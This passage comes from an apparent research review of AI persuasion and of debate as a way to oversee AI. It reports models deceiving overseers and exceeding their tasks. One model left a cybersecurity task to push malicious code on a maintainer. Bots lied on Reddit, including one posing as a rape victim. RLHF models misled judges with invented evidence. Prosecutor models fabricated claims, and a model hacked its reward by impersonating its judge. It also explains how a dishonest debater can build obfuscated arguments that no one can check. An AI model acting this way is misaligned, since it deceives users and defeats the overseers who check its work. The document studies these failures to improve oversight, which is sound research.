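One interpretation of this evidence is that AI persuasion is not very strong. Linch places current systems between a typical person and a typical professional persuader, although they have beaten professionals in experiments. Linch finds those experiments contrived and gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world. On this view, a real persuader has to build relationships, earn trust and choose the right moment, and a 14-minute exchange with a paid stranger leaves most of that out.

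Simon and Tadepalli put more of the blame on attention. AI may be very good at persuading people who listen, but it has no special power to make them listen. David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, takes a compatible view in a reply that Stetson University quotes in *bots facts and persuasion* (2025). A trial lawyer had asked whether fact-heavy persuasion would work on jurors, who can't talk back, and Rand saw every reason to expect it would, as long as they were paying attention.

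Costs fit this explanation too. A model can hold a conversation for almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than one would expect from the price of the text.

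An experiment on Reddit also supports the attention reading. Researchers in Zurich ran AI accounts on the forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of the human users. They also lied, in one case by posing as a rape victim. The members didn't know they were in a study, so the experiment tested persuasion in a natural setting, but they had come to the forum to hear opposing views.

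The disagreement is partly about what "persuasion" means. Linch counts winning attention as part of it, so a system that can't get a hearing is a poor persuader by definition. But the two readings also lead to different predictions. If attention is the main limit, AI should have large effects wherever people already turn to it for advice. Kalla's covert chatbot seems to count against this, since it failed to persuade users who had paid attention to it for eight weeks. If the policy hardly ever came up, attention could still be the main limit. But if it came up often and the chatbot's arguments still had no effect, then people who read a chatbot's answers while doing something else are much harder to persuade than people who sit down to discuss an issue.

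Selection could also explain part of the gap. Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer for such studies may not hold their views very strongly. Voters with firm opinions are less likely to answer a campaign's text message and less likely to change their minds if they do, so getting more people to listen would add people who are harder to persuade.

Scarce attention does little to protect a judge who has to read what a model writes before deciding whether to approve its work. UK AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions a case from the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A maintainer is supposed to read messages from strangers about the project, even though most people would ignore them.

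## What happens when text is optimised against people?

An attacker with a copy of a language model can calculate its gradient, which shows how small changes to the text would change the model's response, and follow it towards a text that works. Nobody can calculate a gradient for a person, so a searcher has to show people finished texts and ask what they think. This takes minutes per reader, compared with a fraction of a second for a model. The answers are noisy because people's ratings drift for reasons unrelated to the text. Readers also remember earlier versions, as Barnes noted. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that even asking people for their opinion after every message may change it, or encourage them to stick to their previous answer.

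### How many readers does a search need?

Suppose one message moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale and another moves them by 11. To find out which is better, an experimenter has to see a one-point difference through the noise. The standard errors in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* imply that people's final ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 16 points, even after allowing for what each person thought at the start. If n people read each message, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 16 × √(2/n). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, it has to be 2.8 standard errors. That gives

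n = 2 × (2.8 × 16 / 1)² ≈ 4,000 readers for each message.

Testing a thousand candidates would require four million readers. At Barnes's price of $3.33 for a ten-minute conversation, that would cost about $13 million, although short messages would be cheaper to test.

A searcher doesn't need to rank every candidate correctly, however, and only has to end up with a good one. Suppose the true effects of a thousand messages follow a bell curve around 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the searcher keeps whichever message scores highest. On average, this is what happens:

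| Readers per message | Readers in total | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 16.1 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 4,000,000 | 13.3 | 13.1 |

When each message is tested on ten readers, the winner appears far better than average but is only slightly better. With a hundred readers per message, the search achieves about half the gain of a perfect test, using a fortieth as many readers as the most careful test. Dropping weak messages early and testing the strong ones on the remaining readers would do better still. But even a perfect test of a thousand messages gains only about three points here, because the messages differ so little. How much a search can achieve against people therefore depends heavily on how much better the best texts are than ordinary ones.

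### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The main direct test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain, some of whom took part more than once. They talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A group that size could compare 19 fixed messages, with 4,000 readers for each. The researchers could compare many more by training a model to predict how people would respond.

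They started with 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained another copy of GPT-4o, the reward model, to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. They also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the last reply a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation afterwards. These extra tasks made it less likely to memorise chance patterns in the data.

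In the later experiments, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies to each message a participant wrote. The participant saw only the reply that the reward model scored highest, so each turn used best-of-n selection with the reward model as the surrogate.

The table compares the gain from this with the gains from other changes. The last column shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the share of the model's claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate.

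| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.6 | None detected |
| Training on successful conversations | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times the computing in initial training | +1.6 | Larger open models were more accurate |
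| Personalisation | +0.4 | – |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o in the last row were about the same size, so the difference between them presumably came from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training. This difference was larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers' trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing.

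The reward model helped weak persuaders most. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Someone could therefore build a persuasive model without getting past a large company's safeguards. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to matter much. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same instruction, so a search across different styles of argument would probably gain more.

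The researchers personalised the conversations by giving the model each person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. In the later experiments, they also gave it the person's age, education, politics and trust in AI. No method of personalisation added as much as one point, which is part of the evidence that different people respond to much the same material.

### What the extra persuasion cost

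The most persuasive settings tended to produce the least accurate claims. To estimate the effect of combining the best model, instruction, training and personalisation, the researchers used the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points. The language model made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

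The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to invent evidence whenever it would be more persuasive than the truth. The model made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and then uses weaker material.

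But the instruction to lie was a weak test, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result still fits the other evidence that readers hardly penalise false claims, so a search for persuasive text can produce less accurate text without selecting for lies.

A smaller experiment gave a different answer about which kind of training helps. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had altered to refuse less, and trained it in three stages:

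1. They trained it on pages from conspiracy websites, which got rid of its remaining refusals.
2. They trained it to copy persuasive arguments from a collection published by Anthropic.
3. They trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, so that it would favour the one that had moved readers further.

They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Each text came from one of the three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Texts from the second stage changed opinions 73 percent more than texts from the first, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The third stage added another 0.03, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral ones.

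In the *Science* experiments, copying successful conversations had added almost nothing, but selecting by predicted effect had worked. The models' different starting points may explain part of the difference. A model just trained on conspiracy websites has a lot to learn about writing an argument, while the Llama models in the British experiments had already learned to hold a conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues also built their pairs from the same arguments they had used in the second stage, so the model had little new to learn in the third. With about 175 people in each group, they could have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. They hadn't preregistered the study, and GPT-4's failure is hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which similar models persuaded people. The study is therefore weak evidence that training on preferences doesn't help.

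### Can a model stand in for the reader?

The British reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations. Most people searching for persuasive text don't have that data, so they use a language model to simulate the reader. The simulated reader costs almost nothing to query, doesn't tire and can be reset at any time. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), for example, describes a small model that learned to persuade a larger one that was no longer being trained. After each turn, the persuader's reward included half of the change in the simulated reader's belief. Rewarding the level of belief instead would have rewarded the persuader even when the reader already agreed.

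Moore and colleagues compared simulated readers with real ones and found a fault in the simulated readers. They wrote a "naive" persuader that only repeats that the proposition is true, or that it is false. On average, a language model playing the reader changed its belief more in response to this than to arguments from GPT-5. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the simulated reader's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments and 0.92 after repetition.

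Moore and colleagues also built a more elaborate surrogate with a small network of related beliefs. It splits each message into separate claims and adjusts the beliefs that each claim bears on. The naive persuader ranked first or second of six under the two simpler surrogates, but last under this one. Anyone who relied on a simple surrogate for the search would have concluded that repetition beats most of the best commercial models.

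A fault like this becomes more dangerous as the search grows. Suppose one candidate in a thousand triggers it, getting an enormous score from the surrogate while having no effect on people. A search of ten candidates has a 1 percent chance of including such a text, while a search of five thousand has a 99 percent chance. Whenever the search includes one, it will select it for its high score, so the larger search usually gives real readers a worse text. Testing on more readers averages out the noise in human trials, but repeated scoring does not remove a surrogate's consistent error.

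Checking that simulated people sound real isn't enough to prevent this. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares simulations with experiments that had already measured each intervention's effect on real people's climate attitudes and behaviour. Simulations with more realistic responses were not reliably better at predicting how much an intervention would change those responses, which is what someone searching for persuasive text needs to know.

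In Moore and colleagues' study, a language model that judged transcripts gave their elaborate surrogate 81 out of 100 for being humanlike, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the two simpler surrogates. But all three were about equally accurate at reproducing the beliefs of particular people, with average errors of 0.143 for the elaborate surrogate and 0.145 for each simpler one. Predicting from another person who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The test covered a single proposition and the differences are tiny, so it doesn't show that any surrogate predicts better than the others, or better than a person with similar initial beliefs.

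One precaution is to train against many different simulated readers. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, take their readers from equations that psychologists and economists use to describe faulty reasoning. One of these equations changes Bayes' rule to

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

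When α and β both equal one, this is the ordinary rule, which took the judge in the earlier example from 30 to 56 percent. After the same testimony, a judge who underweights the evidence (β = 0.5) ends at 43 percent, and one who underweights the starting probability (α = 0.5) ends at 66 percent.

Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade a mixture of such readers. These models changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against readers who follow Bayes' rule, even when the reader was GPT-5-mini. The reasoning is similar to that for optimising triggers on several language models at once. But all the readers in this comparison were models, which may share oddities that people don't have.

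### Searches that carried over to people

Optimising against a surrogate has worked on people when the task was narrow and the surrogate had learned from human behaviour on the same task. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had people choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, either of which might give a reward. They trained one neural network to imitate people's choices and a second to steer the first towards a target square. The second network controlled when each square would give a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both.

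New human players then chose the target square about 70 percent of the time, rather than the roughly 50 percent expected under an even-handed schedule. The network achieved this mainly by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick it. In another task, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. Reordering the symbols increased their errors by about a quarter.

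Altered images have a similar but weaker effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs so that image classifiers would mislabel them, for example labelling a vase as a cat. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. But the alterations often changed the classifiers' answers completely.

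The largest effect on people was a change in brain activity, produced by sentences found through search. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people while they read a thousand sentences. They used the internal activity of the language model GPT2-XL to predict each sentence's effect on the brain's language areas, then searched about 1.8 million other sentences for those predicted to excite or quieten these areas most. In new readers, the exciting sentences produced responses about 86 percent stronger than ordinary sentences did, and the quietening ones produced responses about 98 percent weaker.

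The sentences that excited the language areas were mostly odd, with strange grammar or surprising meanings, while those that quietened them were plain remarks about everyday life. Nobody had to believe any of the sentences, and a strong response may mean only that a sentence takes work to understand, so the method offers no obvious way to find text that people will agree with.

In all three cases, the experimenters could measure the target response quickly and easily, many times for each person. Changing someone's mind about a policy takes minutes, and an experimenter can hardly do it a thousand times with the same person. This makes it much harder to train an equally good surrogate for persuasion.

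### What training on approval teaches

Training a model on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is also a search against people, even when nobody intends one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to catch mistakes. The judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether a computer program, or an answer to a question about a long text, was correct.

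The training made the judges approve more answers without making the model better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The model learned to back up wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried judge would try. The researchers had used the ordinary training method and hadn't asked for this behaviour.

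Those models are long obsolete, but the problem appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

More recently, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) made persuasion the explicit goal. The experiment used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London, from a dataset prepared by Cheng and colleagues. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and was supposed to use only the evidence on record. After each of three speeches, a larger Qwen model playing a juror stated the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in this probability.

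In the harder version, the juror started at 10 percent, so the largest possible rise was 90 percentage points. Before training, the smaller of two prosecutors raised it by 49 points and the larger one by 37. After a hundred training steps, both raised it by 86. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also learned to press the juror directly, with lines like "I urge you to update your belief". These habits carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

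Honest methods also worked on this juror. Across 8,800 conversations, logical appeals were associated with larger changes in belief, but invention and misrepresentation were among the methods most strongly associated with success. The reward did not favour logic over these methods. Some of the inventions weren't deliberate. As training went on, the prosecutors' false claims became easier to spot, but the prosecutors got worse at recognising them as false when Wei and colleagues asked outside the trial.

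Training the models to detect fabrication did not reliably make them more honest persuaders. The best compromise combined instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples, and a reward penalty for misconduct.

Honesty collapsed here, whereas in the British experiments, choosing replies by their predicted effect on people lowered the open models' accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points. Part of the reason must be that Wei and colleagues changed the persuader itself over many rounds, which is a much stronger search than picking one of twelve drafts. But the juror was also a language model, and "I urge you to update your belief" sounds like text that exploits a surrogate for human readers. We don't know how many of the prosecutor's habits would work on human jurors.

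### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Some researchers think that better searches and better models will soon stop producing more persuasion. The best theoretical reason to expect this comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker deserves trust. If listeners could be talked into anything, speakers would exploit them until they gained nothing from listening, and communication would break down. On his view, communication depends on this caution, and a clever text could not switch it off.

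The figures from the *Science* experiments offer some support. Persuasion rose by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing, and at that rate ten more points would take about two million times as much computing. The researchers couldn't detect any benefit from size among the commercial models, which companies had trained using different methods. The reward model added only 0.6 points to models that were already persuasive. If persuasion works mainly by supplying information, it should also slow down as the model runs out of relevant information.

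The best reply is that nobody has searched very hard. Picking one of 20 similar drafts is a weak search compared with those used to attack language models, so its failure is little evidence of what a strong search would find. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o appeared within seven months, without a larger model and apparently without OpenAI aiming for it. AI has also beaten champion debaters, so the best human persuaders can't have been at the limit of persuasiveness. And a persuader can't run out of facts if it invents them.

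Both sides can accept the same averages, because an average doesn't show how much each person moved. Moore and colleagues tracked people's opinions through conversations with GPT-5 and sorted the participants into two groups. Forty people moved an average of 44 points out of 100 towards the model's side, mostly early in the conversation, then drifted partly back. The other 44 people moved only 4 points. The sorting method would have produced two groups from almost any data, so these may not be two kinds of people, but participants did differ widely in how far they moved.

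If the people who hardly moved would resist any text on that subject, the average can't rise much further, because those who did move are getting close to the end of the scale. If they only needed a different text, a search could still raise the average a lot. The weak effect of personalisation favours the first possibility, but personalisation was tested only by giving a model a short profile and the person's own explanation of their view. An experimenter could learn more by giving the people who hadn't moved a quite different argument for the same conclusion and counting how many moved the second time.

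## Does hearing both sides protect a judge?

Nearly all the persuaders in these experiments were alone with the reader, so nobody else could object when a model invented evidence. Courts deal with this problem by letting the other side answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that people supervise AI in the same way.

### From a broad question to one checkable claim

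The simplest version of debate goes like this:

1. Two AI models receive the same question.
2. Each one states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge, who may know much less than either model, reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each model learns to make whatever statements win.

After training, the models can answer questions without debating. Whether they learn to answer honestly depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat the claim as empirical, so it might hold for some questions and judges but not for others.

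In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to check how long the passport office takes, rather than spend days comparing beaches, prices and climates. This works if each debater always makes the strongest point available. If Alice had switched to Hawaii at her second turn, she should have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

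Counting prime numbers gives a more exact example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says that 95 are below 500 and 74 are above. The true numbers are 95 and 73, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice has to split her 74 between two smaller ranges, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and Alice is wrong about whether it is prime. The judge tests that number, and Alice loses. For the primes below a trillion, the same debate would take about forty rounds.

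Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. H reads a question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. If Alice argues for yes with a statement x, and Bob argues for no with a reply y, Alice can win against best play exactly when

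∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, Alice has a statement that keeps the verdict at yes whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating quantifiers. If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once supplied. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

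The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge runs H without mistakes. It also assumes that the designer can choose an H that suits the problem, which isn't possible when the judge is a person.

### A text that no reply can undo

Under this formula, if the true answer to q is no, debate fails when Alice can make a statement x to which Bob has no reply y such that H(q, x, y) = 0. Such a statement could be a reader-specific text, which would work on one judge, or a master key, which would work on nearly all of them.

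Debate can work even if a very persuasive lie convinces the judge for a while, as long as the judge remains open to correction, like the participant whom GPT-4o talked into the chemical-spraying theory and then out of it.

Suppose a judge normally picks the right side in 85 percent of debates, but in 10 percent of debates the dishonest side has a text whose effect no reply can undo. The judge gets all of those wrong and 85 percent of the others right, so accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent. The table compares this with some variations.

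| What happens in the 10 percent of debates | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither side has such a text | 85% |
| Only the dishonest side has one | 76.5% |
| Both sides have one, and the judge believes whichever comes first, in random order | 81.5% |
| The honest side warns the judge, who heeds half the warnings | 80.8% |
| The same, but false warnings spoil 5 percent of the right verdicts in other debates | 76.9% |

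When both sides have such a text, the judge is effectively guessing, which is better than always being wrong. But if both sides had one in every debate, the judge's accuracy would be 50 percent, and winning would be no evidence of being right.

A warning helps only if the judge sees it before reading the text, since by assumption nothing can protect the judge afterwards. The judge must also decide whether to believe the warning, and a dishonest debater can issue the same warning about an honest argument. In the last row, a few false warnings cancel nearly all the benefit of the true ones.

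The 10 percent figure would probably rise with training, because rewarding a debater for every statement that wins amounts to a search for these texts. If only dishonest debaters found such texts, the judge would do no better than chance once those debaters had one in about 41 percent of debates.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when no text is irresistible. Bob beat Alice's prime count because he could tell which half contained the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can find. Dishonest debaters could often build them in experiments where people debated physics questions.

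Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But a debater who could reliably tell which one to challenge could also factor the number, which is far harder than proving it isn't prime.

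Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would be a problem in practice, because the judge might learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To construct one, a debater with a wrong answer picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50 percent chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater argues for this sub-claim, then does the same with others. If ten such sub-claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 1,000. The false ones give the debater plenty of material for defending the wrong answer. The debater doesn't know which ones are false, so the opponent can't find out by asking.

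Inspecting a few steps will rarely help the judge. If an argument has a thousand steps and one flaw, a random sample of twenty steps includes the flaw only 2 percent of the time. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because honest arguments are often long, and a dishonest opponent can insist that they must contain a flaw somewhere. Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who defends it, and another who says it is flawed but can't say where.

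### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He doesn't have to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be right. The debate then works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into a few sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
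3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She divides that sub-claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

At each level, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong. The stakes rise with each level, so if she has been honest throughout, she can make up her earlier losses when the person finally gives a verdict.

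Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only ten percentage points. If she again hides one flaw among ten sub-claims at the next level, he will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

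The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win holds only if she knows the answers to her own sub-claims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of studies do, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, a single error is enough, and ρ is 50.

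A proof in which all 100 steps must be right has a ρ of 100. Bob can defeat such an argument, even a correct one, by expressing a little doubt about every step. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each level, so Alice can introduce only a few at a time.

When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it. An honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing than she does. The method is therefore safer than it is useful, because some true conclusions may have no stable argument that the models can find. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

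*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each question rather than on average over many. After Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, Bob can either win at once by showing that her claim is too sensitive to small errors or pick a sub-claim to pursue. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support are then false examples, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one at random. If the debate has three such levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1 in 64, and about 300 repetitions raise it to 99 percent. With 99 papers or sub-claims at every level, checking everything would take nearly a million judgments.

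Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment is the answers people give. The proofs for both protocols take the person's answer at the last level as the truth. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in people's answers, which a protocol can overcome by asking enough times, from systematic error. A text that fools nearly every judge produces systematic error, which adding judges would not remove.

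### What happened with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, except for passages the debaters quoted. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60 percent without help. Model judges answered 76 percent correctly, compared with 48 percent. Using best-of-n to make the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which fits the idea that truth has an advantage in debate.

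In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and debate helped much less. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters revealing evidence in a text the judge couldn't see, rather than from exposing lies.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom made three statements of up to 100 words. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate about them, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about their topic.

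Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy changed it from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 48 to 68 percent, a range that includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. The consultancy group started ten points higher, and the nine-point difference between the groups at the end could easily be due to chance.

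Judges who felt very sure after a debate were more reliable. The 28 percent who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. Combining the verdicts of several judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks work even when the other side gets to speak. In the study, 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or early information that could anchor the judge's view. These tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

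However, the opponent had no chance to expose the trick, because the researchers wrote an ordinary debate first, then rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's speeches unchanged. A live opponent might have reduced the effect by pointing out a fallacy. On the other hand, the tricks were mild compared with those a model might learn from training on judges' verdicts.

Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the side using a trick. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. This suggests that flagging a trick could help. But participants identified a side after giving their verdict, so some may have called it biased because they had already decided against it.

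Speaking order seemed to matter more than any trick. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the same order for every debate about a given story, so the truthful side may have gone first in the two easier stories.

### What happened with model judges

Model judges are easy to mislead when they hear only one side. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, a 2026 study of 14 models, found that judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10 percent when the explanation was empty. Explanations written under instructions to be persuasive misled judges no more on average than plain justifications.

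Hearing both sides doesn't reliably fix this. Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models, with these results:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were clearly more than chance. Most of these models already had good knowledge of the subject, so a debate offered them much less new information than it offered the human judges.

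The researchers also instructed some models to hold the false general belief. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent. Neither model was very easy to correct, though a model following an instruction to believe something may be harder to correct than one that is actually mistaken.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when debate will help. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy.

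Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique.

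### Training against the judge

The models in these experiments had not been trained to win debates. Training models to win puts much more pressure on the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* approximates that pressure with best-of-n selection, using the judge's approval as the score. On difficult programming problems, this made the judge approve more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed the effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference, although the experiments covered only 28 questions.

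In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The judge was the weaker Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them, and the judge often rewarded these solutions despite wrong answers. Because the same trick worked on so many questions, it was close to a universal argument for this judge.

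With a critic, the model didn't develop this habit. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when a program checked the answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then held steady, whereas without a critic it declined as training continued. This steadiness would matter more in real use, because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

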